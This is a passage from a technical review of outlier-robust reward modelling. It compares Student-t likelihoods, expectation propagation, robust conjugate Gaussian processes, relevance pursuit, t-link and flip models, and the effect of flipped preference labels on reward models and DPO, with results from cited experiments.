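Expectation propagation replaces each rating's Student-t factor with a Gaussian one and improves these factors in turn. For each rating, the algorithm removes the current Gaussian factor and multiplies in the exact Student-t factor. It then computes the mean and variance of the result numerically and chooses a new Gaussian factor that gives the approximation the same mean and variance. Because the algorithm matches the overall mean and variance rather than the shape of one peak, the approximation can cover two peaks.

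Jylänki and colleagues tested this on a curve with two contradictory outliers in a region with no other data. Long Monte Carlo runs showed that the posterior had two peaks there. The Laplace approximation concentrated tightly around one peak, while expectation propagation covered both but put too much probability in the tails. Jylänki and colleagues describe this as a choice between false certainty and false uncertainty, and prefer false uncertainty. That also seems safer in a reward model, since a wide posterior can prompt someone to collect another rating.

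However, the updates may never converge. A moderately outlying rating can require a Gaussian factor with negative variance, and when two such ratings conflict, each update overshoots and undoes the other. The usual fix is to apply only part of each update. In the same example, the updates kept oscillating at 80% of the full step and converged slowly at 50%. Only steps below 30% converged for every order of updates. When the fast updates failed, Jylänki and colleagues therefore switched to a slower algorithm that is guaranteed to reach a stable solution.

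Variational methods approximate the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The most common version treats the rewards and the ratings' noise variances $V_i$ as independent in the posterior, though they aren't. For example, a rating of 2 must have had a large variance if the reward is 7, but not if it is 3. Ignoring this dependence makes the approximate posterior too narrow, and every rating, even an outlier, narrows it further. Another version, which replaces each likelihood factor with a Gaussian lower bound, was also overconfident when Jylänki and colleagues compared its predictions with Monte Carlo results on house prices.

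Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior, usually by updating the rewards and the variances $V_i$ in turn. Given enough time, it can represent a posterior with any number of peaks. Its main drawback is that it is slow, and a basic version can also get stuck for long periods at small values of $\sigma$.

### The experiments of 2009 and 2011

Vanhatalo and colleagues compared Gaussian and Student-t noise on four datasets. Two were synthetic and came from Radford Neal's curve with outliers and Jerome Friedman's function of ten inputs. For Friedman's function, the team generated ten training sets, each with ten random outliers among its 100 points. The other two datasets contained real measurements of Boston house prices and the quality of concrete castings. The team measured errors as distances from the true function on the synthetic data and by tenfold cross-validation on the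 real data.

| Data | Observations | Gaussian error | Student-t error (Laplace) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neal | 100 | 0.393 | 0.028 |
| Friedman | 100 | 0.324 | 0.220 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Concrete quality | 215 | 0.230 | 0.231 |

The Student-t model did much better than the Gaussian model on data with deliberately added outliers, but its gain on other data was modest or absent. On the concrete dataset, Monte Carlo fitting reduced the error to 0.197, but the difference from the Gaussian model was not statistically significant. The choice of data also favoured the Student-t, because earlier experiments had found it better than the Gaussian on all four datasets.

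The results were more favourable on predictive density, which improved significantly on all four datasets. This score is the probability that the model assigned to the held-out observations, so it penalises confident mistakes. On the concrete dataset, the Student-t model therefore estimated its uncertainty better, even though its predictions were no closer to the observed values.

Two years later, Jylänki and colleagues repeated the comparison with more fitting methods, dropping Neal's curve and adding 1,030 measurements of the compressive strength of concrete. The Student-t model again had the better predictive density on every dataset, whichever approximation they used. Its mean absolute error was also significantly lower, except on concrete quality, where only expectation propagation with $\nu = 4$ helped. They suspected that the noise in the concrete quality data varied with the inputs,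 which a Student-t likelihood does not model.

Monte Carlo sampling gave significantly better predictions than every approximation on the Friedman and compressive strength data, though it took far longer. The times below include setting the kernel parameters and are relative to the Laplace approximation. All the approximations had $\nu$ fixed at 4.

| Method | Average relative time |
| --- | --- |
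| Gaussian likelihood | 0.07 |
| Expectation propagation | 0.8 |
| Laplace | 1 |
| Variational, Gaussian bounds | 1.6 |
| Variational, independent variances | 15 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 280 |

When expectation propagation also had to estimate $\nu$, which is itself difficult, its time rose to 7. In the table, Laplace fitting takes about 14 times as long as fitting the Gaussian model, whereas the 2009 paper reported only 50% extra time. Jylänki and colleagues warn that such figures depend heavily on the implementation.

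These older results made a fair case for Student-t noise over Gaussian noise when a dataset contains outliers, but modellers now have other robust methods to choose from, some of which need no approximation.

### Robust conjugate Gaussian processes

Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch kept the Gaussian noise model and changed the way the posterior learns from data. In *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression* they replace the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with a weighted loss that is quadratic in the reward, so the posterior remains an exact Gaussian. In the version they recommend, rating $i$ has the noise variance

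$$\sigma_i^2 = \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{(y_i-m)^2}{c^2}\right),$$

where $m$ is the prior mean and $c$ is the distance at which the noise variance doubles. The formula also contains a small correction to $y_i$. Nothing needs iterating, since the weights depend only on the ratings and the prior mean, both of which are known in advance.

The drawback of that convenience is that the method discounts ratings for being far from the prior mean, not from the other ratings. The following example has a reply with five ratings, one of them bad, and keeps the earlier settings (a prior mean of 6, a prior variance of 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\nu = 4$). Altamirano and colleagues suggest choosing $c$ from the expected share of outliers. With one bad rating in five, this gives the smallest $c$ for which four fifths of the ratings lie within $c$ of the prior mean. The last column gives the Gaussian estimate with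 the bad rating deleted.

| Ratings | Gaussian | Student-t | Robust conjugate | Bad rating deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 6 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 8.8 |

In the first row, the bad rating is far from 6 and the robust conjugate method works well. In the second row, four raters agree that the reply is excellent and a bored rater gives it an average score. The bored rater keeps full weight while the other four lose half of theirs, so the estimate is worse than the plain Gaussian estimate.

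*Robust and Conjugate Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Processes* documents this sensitivity to the prior mean, along with unreliable uncertainty estimates and the need to guess the share of outliers. In one example, the Dow Jones index plunged briefly one afternoon in April 2013 after hackers posted false news of explosions at the White House. The original method fitted the index worse than a standard Gaussian process did, because its prior mean, the average over two days, happened to be close to the crash prices.

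The 2025 version centres the weights on the model's own prediction from earlier observations and takes $c$ from the variance of that prediction. In a test on 46,800 prices from one trading day, with an artificial crash, its error was 0.145, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for Student-t models fitted in three different ways and 0.54 for the Gaussian model. Its predictive density was slightly better than that of any of the Student-t models. Fitting took 9 seconds, compared with about 29 for the Student-t and 8 for the Gaussian. However, the method relies on observations that arrive in time order and resemble their neighbours, and replies to unrelated questions have no such order.

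*Outlier-Robust Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Rooijakkers, Rønneberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robust conjugate model for several outputs measured at the same input. It centres the weights for each output on what the other outputs predict. If raters scored replies on accuracy and tone, this would mean checking a reply's accuracy score against its tone score. The main comparison used the heating and cooling loads of buildings, with 576 training points. With uniformly distributed outliers added, the Student-t model had a lower error than the conjugate model (0.14 against 0.17) and a better predictive density. Without outliers, the conjugate model matched the Gaussian at 0.12, while the Student-t model stayed at 0.14 and had a worse predictive density. The conjugate model's total running time was orders of magnitude shorter than the Student-t model's.

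Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2026) avoid that drawback on clean data with a flat-topped weight. Observations within a distance $L$ of the centre count exactly as in a standard Gaussian process, and only those further out lose weight. They use this in Bayesian optimisation, where a model is used repeatedly to choose the next option to try, and measure regret, the total shortfall compared with always picking the best option. Over $T$ trials, the average regret per trial still tends to zero if the number of corrupted observations grows no faster than $T^{1/4}$, even if each corruption is infinitely large. For an adaptive version, the limit on that growth is $T^{1/7}$.

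For human raters, the limit on how many answers can be corrupted matters more than the freedom in how large the corruptions can be. The limit grows as the fourth root of the number of answers, so it allows on the order of 10 bad answers in 10,000, and the permitted share shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. If a constant 5% of a rater pool clicks at random, the guarantee does not apply. Ezzerg and colleagues found that their algorithms coped in practice with more corruption than the theory covers, on the order of $T^{1/3}$, but that share also shrinks towards zero.

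### Relevance pursuit

A Student-t likelihood applies the same discount rule to every rating, including the good ones. Ament, Santorella and colleagues, in *Robust Gaussian Processes via Relevance Pursuit*, argue that this wastes information when only a few observations are bad. Their method, presented in 2024, gives every observation the ordinary noise variance $\sigma^2$ and adds an extra variance $\rho_i$ to a small set of suspects. With everything else held fixed, the value of $\rho_i$ that maximises the marginal likelihood has a simple form:

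$$\rho_i = \max\left\{0,\ (y_i-\mu_{-i})^2 - v_{-i}\right\}.$$

Here $\mu_{-i}$ and $v_{-i}$ are the mean and variance of the prediction for rating $i$ from all the other ratings. A rating counts as a possible outlier only if it is unlikely under that prediction.

On its own, this rule would also flag good ratings that happen to have a larger error than usual. The algorithm therefore starts with no suspected outliers and adds the ratings that raise the marginal likelihood most, refitting the model as it adds them. It then picks the best of the fitted models, using a prior that favours few outliers. A flagged rating's extra variance can shrink back to zero if the rating looks reasonable once the model has discounted others.

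For the ratings 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, the four 7s predict 6.94 with a variance of 0.31. The 2 is 4.94 below that prediction, so its $\rho$ is about 24 and its total noise variance is nearly a hundred times the normal value. The estimate becomes 6.9. For 9, 9, 9, 9 and 6, it becomes 8.8, which is as good as deleting the bored rater's score. The method compares each rating with the others, so it can detect a bad rating even when that rating is close to the prior mean.

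Ament and colleagues emphasize corruptions that fall within the normal range of the data. In their illustration, a Student-t model fitted by a variational method strays from the true curve much as a Gaussian model does, while relevance pursuit finds the corrupted points. They also prove that a closely related greedy search comes within a constant factor of the best achievable marginal likelihood. The proof assumes a well-conditioned covariance matrix, which a dataset full of near-identical replies might not produce.

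The method takes several times as much computation as a standard Gaussian process because it fits the model repeatedly. BoTorch, an open-source library, includes an implementation, so the method is easy to try. On the Dow Jones data, where the original robust conjugate method failed, the 2025 spatio-temporal paper found that the crash did not distort the relevance pursuit fit.

### A learned mixture of good and bad observations

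*Variational Outlier-Robust Gaussian Process Regression with Generative Modeling* (Majal and Chughtai, August 2026) describes another rival model, which gives each observation a 50% prior chance of being ordinary, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Otherwise, the noise variance is $\sigma^2$ divided by a random factor from a gamma distribution. With the paper's settings, this second case amounts to a Student-t with two degrees of freedom whose width the model learns from the data. An observation that looks ordinary can therefore have almost the full Gaussian weight, while the model uses very heavy tails for a suspicious one.

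The tests used 100 training points and replaced between 0 and 80% of them with outliers. The new model had the lowest error at most contamination levels on synthetic data with outliers spread over one side of the curve. It clearly outperformed the Student-t and robust conjugate models on air-quality readings with asymmetric outliers, but was only competitive on building energy use, where the outliers were symmetric. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from handling one-sided errors, which could plausibly occur in ratings if careless raters tend to click the top of the scale.

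Majal and Chughtai report only prediction error, so we don't know whether the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. The model is also slow to fit. With 1,000 training points, its median fitting time was 336 seconds, compared with 124 for the Student-t model, 63 for the robust conjugate model and 15 for the Gaussian. The robust conjugate model took about four times as long as the Gaussian here, longer than its inventors' description of "virtually no additional cost" suggests.

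### Outliers that cluster

Most of these tests scatter the outliers at random, so each bad value has good values nearby that conflict with it. Clustered outliers lie close together and err in the same direction. *Robust and Conjugate Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Processes* includes several tests with clustered outliers, one of which made them 5% of 200 simulated observations. In that test, the version with moving weights did not follow the outliers, but the original robust conjugate model did, even though the experimenters had set its parameters using clean data.

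Another test used monthly temperatures from 571 places in the United Kingdom, with false readings added at neighbouring places in November 2023. The standard model's error for that month was 3.30, compared with 0.79 for the robust one. The false readings also worsened the December forecast, where the error was 3.84 for the standard model and 1.38 for the robust one.

Neither test included a Student-t model. The test with an artificial stock market crash did, and the Student-t models came close to the best method. But a crash is a favourable case for them because it is a brief cluster of bad values with thousands of good prices on either side. Where the bad values outnumber the good ones nearby, a Student-t likelihood provides no way to tell which group is wrong.

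Under the settings used above, when one reply gets three ratings of 7 and two of 2, the estimate is 6.8, so the model still rejects the two 2s. When it gets two 7s and three 2s, the posterior has peaks at 6.6 and 2.5, and the one at 2.5 is taller. Relevance pursuit has a similar problem, because each bad rating in a cluster is predicted well by the other bad ratings.

In a Gaussian process, the cluster can also spread over many replies. If raters score long replies too generously, a long reply's nearest neighbours are other long replies with the same inflated ratings, so no residual is large and the model fits the shared error as part of the reward.

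These comparisons used data on concrete, house prices, buildings, air, share prices and weather, none of it from human raters. In most cases the experimenters also created the outliers by replacing values at random, which makes the errors independent of one another and usually conspicuous. A person who misreads the instructions, by contrast, makes the same mistake in every answer.

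## What counts as an outlier when raters only choose between two answers

A rating of 2 stands out among four 7s because it is five points away from them. When raters only choose between A and B, there is no such distance, and a wrong choice looks the same as a right one. A choice can therefore be an outlier only if it contradicts a confident prediction.

Repeating the same comparison does not produce such a prediction. Suppose four of five raters choose A over B. With a flat prior, the best fit under every link function gives A an 80% chance of winning, because A won 80% of the comparisons. The links differ only in the reward difference that corresponds to 80%, which is 0.84 for probit, 1.39 for logistic and 0.94 for a link based on the Student-t distribution with $\nu = 4$. None of them discounts the fifth rater's choice, whereas a Student-t likelihood for ratings almost removes the influence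 of a lone rating of 2.

The contradiction has to come from other comparisons. If A has often beaten C and C has often beaten B, or if replies like A usually beat replies like B, then the model predicts that A will beat B, and a choice of B is surprising. The kernel limits how surprising it can be. In the earlier example of two paraphrased replies, each reward had a prior variance of 1 and the covariance was 0.8, so their difference has a variance of only $1 + 1 - 1.6 = 0.4$. A difference of 4 would be more than six prior standard deviations from zero, so a comparison of two paraphrases can hardly ever be an outlier, however careless the rater was.

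### The t-link

Thurstone's model adds Gaussian noise to what the rater perceives. To allow for occasional large errors, suppose instead that the rater perceives the difference $r(A)-r(B)$ with a Student-t error of scale $s$, and picks A if the perceived difference is positive. Then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = F_\nu\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{s}\right),$$

where $F_\nu$ is the cumulative Student-t distribution. This is the t-link, and statisticians call regression with it robit regression.

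The noise here is added to the difference between the two outputs' rewards. Giving each output its own independent Student-t error, as in the model for ratings, leads to a slightly different link, because the difference of two such errors is not Student-t unless $\nu = 1$. In that case the errors are Cauchy, and two errors of scale $\sigma$ have a Cauchy difference with scale $2\sigma$. In the limit of infinite $\nu$, the errors and their difference are Gaussian. The t-link follows exactly if the two errors in a comparison share one random variance, as they might when a distracted rater misjudges both outputs. The tails fall off at the same rate whether the errors are independent or share a variance, so the choice probably matters little.

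*Parameter Expansion and Efficient Inference* (Lewandowski, Liu and Vander Wiel, 2010) describes how to fit robit regression with a reweighting loop like the one for ratings. The loop must also estimate the difference the rater perceived, since the data contain only the choice.

With $\nu = 4$ and $s = 1$, a choice that contradicts a predicted difference of 4 gets a weight of 0.17, and one that contradicts a difference of 1 gets 0.71. If the model rates the two outputs equally, the weight is 1 whichever output the rater picks. A careless choice between outputs of similar quality therefore keeps nearly full weight, and raters presumably make most of their mistakes on such pairs.

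### How hard a contradicted prediction pulls

Let $d$ be the chosen output's reward minus the rejected output's, so $d$ is negative when the choice contradicts the model. The penalty for the comparison is $-\log F(d)$, where $F$ is a link with density $f$, and the comparison's influence is $f(d)/F(d)$.

The table below gives the influence at $d = -4$, with each link in its standard form. It includes the flip model, in which a fixed share of comparisons is recorded the wrong way round. With a flip rate of 5%, the probability of the observed choice is $0.05 + 0.9\,F(d)$, where $F$ is an ordinary link.

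| Link | Influence at −4 | As the contradiction grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probit | 4.2 | grows without limit |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 0.98 | levels off at 1 |
| t-link, ν = 4 | 0.83 | falls slowly, as 4/\|d\| |
| Cauchy | 0.24 | falls slowly, as 1/\|d\| |
| Flip model on a logistic link | 0.24 | falls exponentially |
| Flip model on a probit link | 0.002 | falls faster than exponentially |

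The probit link has the same weakness to outliers as a Gaussian likelihood for ratings. The logistic link, which Bradley-Terry uses, behaves more like a Laplace likelihood, so Bradley-Terry already has some protection against them.

This comparison is not quite fair, though, because a difference of 4 implies different choice probabilities under different links. An output that is 4 units better loses about once in 32,000 comparisons under probit, once in 56 under the logistic link, and once in 13 under the Cauchy link, so a choice that contradicts the model at $-4$ is less surprising under the Cauchy link than under the other two.

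The next table repeats the calculation with the links on a common scale, each stretched so that a difference of 1 means an 84% chance of winning, as it does under probit. For the last column, suppose that other comparisons have left the model with a Gaussian belief that A is 3 units better than B, with a standard deviation of 1, and then one rater wrongly picks B. The column gives the new peak of the posterior, which was at 3 before that choice.

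| Link | Influence at −1 | At −2 | At −4 | Estimate after one wrong choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probit | 1.53 | 2.37 | 4.23 | 1.3 |
| Logistic | 1.40 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| t-link, ν = 7 | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| t-link, ν = 4 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| Cauchy | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| Flip model on logistic | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 2.9 |
| Flip model on probit | 1.33 | 0.46 | under 0.001 | 3.0 |

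The common scale widens the gap between the logistic link and the t-link with $\nu = 4$. At $-4$, where the two had nearly equal influence before, the t-link now has about half the influence of the logistic link and a fifth of the influence of probit. But predictions that strong are uncommon, and changing the likelihood gains little at $-2$, where the logistic model already gives the other output a 97% chance. There, the t-link reduces the influence by about a fifth compared with the logistic link and moves the estimate in the last column from 1.5 to 1.7.

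The row for $\nu = 7$ shows why. Lewandowski and colleagues note that robit regression with $\nu$ of about 7 approximates logistic regression, and on the common scale the two links differ in influence by about 1% as far out as $-2$. De Freitas and Azevedo (2024), in *Regression models for binary data with scale mixtures of centered skew-normal link functions*, add that the same family can also approximate probit, which it does when $\nu$ is large. Bradley-Terry is in effect already a t-link with moderately heavy tails. Switching from probit to a t-link therefore adds a lot of protection against confident contradictions, but switching from Bradley-Terry adds much less unless $\nu$ is very small.

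A very small $\nu$ makes near-certain preferences harder to fit. Under the Cauchy link, an output needs a lead of about 17 units on the common scale to win 99% of its comparisons, compared with 2.3 under probit and 2.8 under the logistic link. If some replies really do win almost every time, the Cauchy model can fit them only by stretching the reward function, which a smooth prior penalizes. Computation can also be harder. With the probit or logistic link, a Gaussian prior always leads to a posterior with one peak, but with the t-link or the flip model the posterior may have several, so the difficulties with separate peaks return.

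Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) state in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* that the t-link is more robust than the logistic and probit links when some labels are flipped. The tables support this, though the advantage over the logistic link is modest. They extend their theory to robit regression, but their experiments use only softmax regression, which is logistic regression for several classes. The corruption in those experiments comes from faulty computers rather than wrong labels.

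### Modelling the flips directly

A t-link treats a wrong choice as a large error of perception, which becomes less likely as the gap between the outputs grows, whereas a flip model treats it as a slip, such as clicking the wrong button, which is equally likely for every pair. Under the flip model, nearly all wrong choices must be slips once the gap is large, so they have almost no effect on the fit.

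The model also gives the probability that a given choice was flipped. With a 5% flip rate and a probit link, that probability is 5% when the two outputs are equally good, the same as before seeing the choice. If the rater chooses the output whose reward is lower by 1, it rises to 22%. It is 69% for a difference of 2 and 99.9% for a difference of 4. Even a likelihood designed for wrong choices can therefore detect them only where one output is already clearly better.

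A pair's win rate alone can't determine the flip rate. An 80% win rate for A over B fits equally well with no flips and a lead of 0.84, a 5% flip rate and a lead of 0.97, or a 20% flip rate and an infinite lead. To separate these, the modeller needs pairs whose order is beyond doubt. If the modeller instead fixes the rate at 5%, the model can't predict a win rate above 95%, which will be wrong for some pairs.

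John Copas proposed the logistic version in 1988. Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, criticise it because its weight depends only on the size of the predicted difference, so it discounts correct answers along with wrong ones. At a 5% flip rate and a difference of 4, the weight is 0.26 for both. But the weight multiplies the gap between the answer and its predicted probability, and the flip model makes that gap larger for correct answers. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving a correct choice with an influence of 0.017 under the flip model and 0.018 under plain logistic regression. The objection therefore seems to matter little in practice.

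Their other objection is stronger. The flip rate may vary from one pair to the next in ways that nobody can specify, for example because raters make more mistakes on long replies. Hung and colleagues therefore leave the flips out of the model and change the fitting criterion instead. Maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence between the data and the model, whereas they minimise the γ-divergence, which multiplies each answer's influence by a power of the (suitably normalised) probability that the model gave to that answer. Answers with very low probability under the model then have little influence on the fit, while those with high probability keep almost all their weight.

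With a large enough power, this method recovers the right coefficients even when the flip rate varies between inputs, as long as flips in both directions are equally likely for each input. For comparisons, this means that for each pair, raters are as likely to choose B when A is better as to choose A when B is better. Raters who favour the longer reply break this condition, and changing the power does not correct the problem. A larger power makes the estimate less precise when the data are clean.

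### What flipped answers cost in practice

Hayashi and Eguchi (2025), in *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation*, tested such methods on wrong labels. They simulated 400 yes-or-no answers that depended on two features through a logistic model. They then replaced between 5% and 20% of the answers with draws from the same model with its coefficients reversed, which is just what a flip model assumes. Besides plain logistic regression, they fitted the γ-divergence and a close relative, the density power divergence. (With the power set to 1, the latter amounts to minimising the squared gap between the answer and its predicted probability, a measure known to forecasters as the Brier score.)

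The robust methods did better, but the largest gap in any setting was only about an eighth of a percentage point. With 20% of the answers drawn from the reversed model, plain logistic regression classified 80.82% of new cases correctly and the best robust method 80.95%. These are averages over 1,000 simulated datasets, so the difference may well be real, though it is too small for most people to notice.

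A likely reason is that random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If 20% of choices are flipped, an output that should win 95% of the time wins 77% of the time. It is still the favourite, and accuracy depends only on which output is the favourite. The estimated reward difference comes out too small, but accuracy does not measure that. The model was also very simple, with two coefficients and 400 answers, so no single wrong label could change the fit much.

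A Gaussian process is flexible enough to fit individual wrong labels. In *Outlier Robust Gaussian Process Classification*, Kim and Ghahramani (2008) addressed this with a two-class classifier that allows for labelling errors both near the class boundary and far from it. They fitted it with expectation propagation and tested it in simulations.

*Robust Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification* (Hernández-Lobato, Hernández-Lobato and Dupont, 2011) extended the idea to more than two classes. Each class has its own Gaussian process, and the label is normally the class whose function is highest, but with some small probability it is a random draw from all the classes. For two classes, a 10% chance of a random label equals a 5% chance of a flip, since half of the random labels are right by luck. The model learns the probability of a random label from the data, starting from a prior with a mean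 of 10%, and also estimates the chance that each particular label is random.

They compared their model with two others. One was a standard Gaussian process classifier, which accounts for odd labels by adding Gaussian noise to the functions, much as a probit link does. The other put heavy tails on the functions themselves. They used four datasets of 178 to 319 cases each, split each one at random 100 times, and replaced up to 20% of the training labels with random ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the classes.

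| Dataset | Random labels | Flip-type model | Gaussian noise | Heavy-tailed functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thyroid | 0% | 94.2 | 93.9 | 90.0 |
| Thyroid | 20% | 89.5 | 85.9 | 85.7 |
| Wine | 0% | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Wine | 20% | 96.6 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Glass | 0% | 65.2 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| Glass | 20% | 59.7 | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| SVMguide2 | 0% | 76.3 | 74.6 | 72.8 |
| SVMguide2 | 20% | 72.8 | 71.4 | 67.5 |

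At 20%, the flip-type model beats the standard one by 1 to 4 percentage points, a far larger lead than in the linear simulation, and it does no worse on the original labels. The experiment favored the flip-type model because the team produced the errors in exactly the way that model assumes. The result for heavy-tailed functions is weak evidence about the t-link. Those tails are in the prior rather than the likelihood, and Hernández-Lobato and colleagues suspect that the method did badly because its software used the Laplace approximation.

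A high outlier probability also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In the glass data, with no labels altered, the model gave seven cases an outlier probability above 50%. All three classifiers almost always misclassified these cases when they were in the test set. This confirms that the cases are hard to predict, but nobody checked whether their labels were wrong. In preference data, a flagged choice could equally come from a rater with unusual but consistent taste.

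Flip models are also easy to combine with methods for choosing which data to collect. *Active Learning with Weak Supervision for Gaussian Processes* (Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2022) uses a flip model on a probit link where the experimenter can pay more for a more accurate label. Its method picks both the next case to label and the accuracy to buy, based on the information gained per unit of cost. This requires knowing the flip rate at each price, which a company that hires raters would have to estimate, and the rates may differ between raters.

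### Rating scales as ordered categories

Comparisons are the simplest kind of ordered category, and a similar likelihood works for ratings from 1 to 5. The rater perceives the reward plus some error, and a set of cutpoints $c_1 < c_2 < \dots$ divides the perceived values into categories. The probability of a rating of $m$ is

$$P(y=m) = G(c_m - r(x)) - G(c_{m-1} - r(x)),$$

where $G$ is the cumulative distribution of the error, and the outermost cutpoints are minus and plus infinity. The modeller estimates the cutpoints along with the reward, so the step from 4 to 5 can be larger than the step from 3 to 4. With two categories, one cutpoint at zero and a reward difference in place of $r(x)$, this becomes the likelihood for a comparison.

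If the cutpoints are evenly spaced, modeling ratings with cutpoints instead of treating them as plain numbers makes little difference to the influence of an outlying rating. With cutpoints at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 and an error scale of 1, a rating of 1 for a reply with a reward of 5 has an influence of magnitude 3.8 under Gaussian errors and 0.91 under Student-t errors with $\nu = 4$. Treating the rating as a plain number gives magnitudes of 4 and 1.

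The likelihoods behave differently at the ends of the scale. If a reply has a reward of 6.5, the highest rating it can get is 5. A Gaussian likelihood for plain numbers treats this as an error of 1.5 points and wrongly pulls the reward down. A Student-t likelihood also pulls it down, but a little less. The ordered-category likelihood treats 5 as the expected rating and raises the reward slightly. Some apparent outliers near the top of the scale therefore come from the scale's upper limit, and cutpoints handle them better than heavy tails do.

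The theorem mentioned earlier, that maximum likelihood cannot give ordered-category models a redescending influence whatever the error distribution $G$, comes from Momozaki and Nakagawa's *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach* (2022). It concerns an outlier's influence on the coefficients, so it is consistent with the tables above, where a comparison's influence on the reward falls towards zero under the t-link. In a linear model, the reward is a sum of features times coefficients, so an answer's influence on a coefficient is its influence on the reward multiplied by the feature. Under the t-link, the influence on the reward eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the feature, so the product settles at a constant. Hayashi and Eguchi study essentially the same product for yes-or-no answers, and find that it grows without limit under probit and stays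 bounded under the Cauchy link.

The theorem doesn't apply to a flip model, because its probabilities stay between 5% and 95% and so don't correspond to any error distribution $G$. The model's influence falls so fast that the product goes to zero as well.

Momozaki and Nakagawa tested what the constant means in practice. They simulated 200 answers in five ordered categories and replaced 5% or 10% of the values of the main feature with numbers around 20, where normal values are around 0. They compared maximum likelihood under the correct link, maximum likelihood under a Cauchy link, and the two divergence methods. The table gives the share of new, clean cases each method classified correctly when the true errors were Gaussian. The last column uses the density power divergence with a power of 0.5.

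| Replaced feature values | Probit | Cauchy link | Density power divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 68.5% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| 5% | 41.6% | 57.8% | 68.3% |
| 10% | 42.1% | 43.4% | 67.9% |

The Cauchy link prevented more than half of the damage with 5% outliers but was barely better than probit with 10%. Each outlier has a fixed influence however extreme it is, so twice as many outliers have about twice the effect on the coefficients. The divergence method lost less than one percentage point throughout. Results with logistic errors followed the same pattern. The Cauchy link did much better against milder outliers, scoring 67.2% when the 5% of replaced values were around 5 instead of 20, close to the divergence method's 67.7%.

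This experiment corrupts the inputs, not the answers. The closest equivalent in reward modelling is a reply whose features are far from those of all other replies and whose rating does not fit the trend. In a reward model with a Bayesian last layer, a few such replies could distort the coefficients in the same way. They could not do this with a squared exponential kernel, because each would have almost no covariance with the other replies, so its rating would change little beyond its own reward.

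## Robust losses for neural reward models

A neural reward model learns which replies count as similar from the comparisons, including the wrong ones, whereas a Gaussian process's kernel fixes this in advance. The network also has enough parameters to fit one wrong comparison without changing its other predictions much. But these networks usually train with the Bradley-Terry likelihood, which already caps the influence of a single comparison, so a robust loss has to improve on a baseline that is already fairly robust.

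Most robust losses for language models modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ as the reward of reply $y$ and fits these rewards with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Here $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the reply's probabilities under the model in training and under its starting version.

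### What random flips do to an ordinary fit

Random flips do little harm to accuracy until they are very common. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the training labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. (That scale is generous, because guessing is right half the time. A model that keeps 79% of a best accuracy of 70% is right only 55% of the time.)

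In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test on HH, Anthropic's set of about 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average margin (the chosen reply's reward minus the rejected reply's) was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of labels were flipped for a network with 86 million parameters and about 33% for one with 2 billion.

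Flipped labels shrink the margins that DPO learns. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, DPO learns a margin of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ for each pair, where $q$ is the probability that a recorded choice favours the better reply, errors included. At a flip rate of 20%, the margin falls from 2.94 to 1.21 for a reply that should win 95% of the time, and from 0.41 to 0.24 for one that should win 60% of the time, so strong preferences shrink more than mild ones. Some shrinkage can help, because reward models tend to be overconfident. Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the labels halved the calibration error of a model trained on UltraFeedback.

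Adding noise does more damage to the finished language model when the noise rate is already high. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), ten extra percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's reply to a reference reply. Training still helped at 45% noise.

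Newer results also show that reward models can tolerate moderate random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded comparisons and replaced some of the labels with random ones. The score on RewardBench, a standard test where guessing gets 0.5, was 0.80 with 25% random labels, 0.76 with 50% and 0.53 with 100%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the scaling trend for reward models held, with a slightly looser fit, when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong. Those errors came from the Bradley-Terry model, so they fell mostly on close pairs, as the likelihood assumes.

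### Errors that depend on the replies

People's mistakes aren't random, and it matters which comparisons they get wrong. Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. If that holds generally, any method that discounts surprising answers will tend to miss the most harmful errors, because a wrong choice between two similar replies is not surprising.

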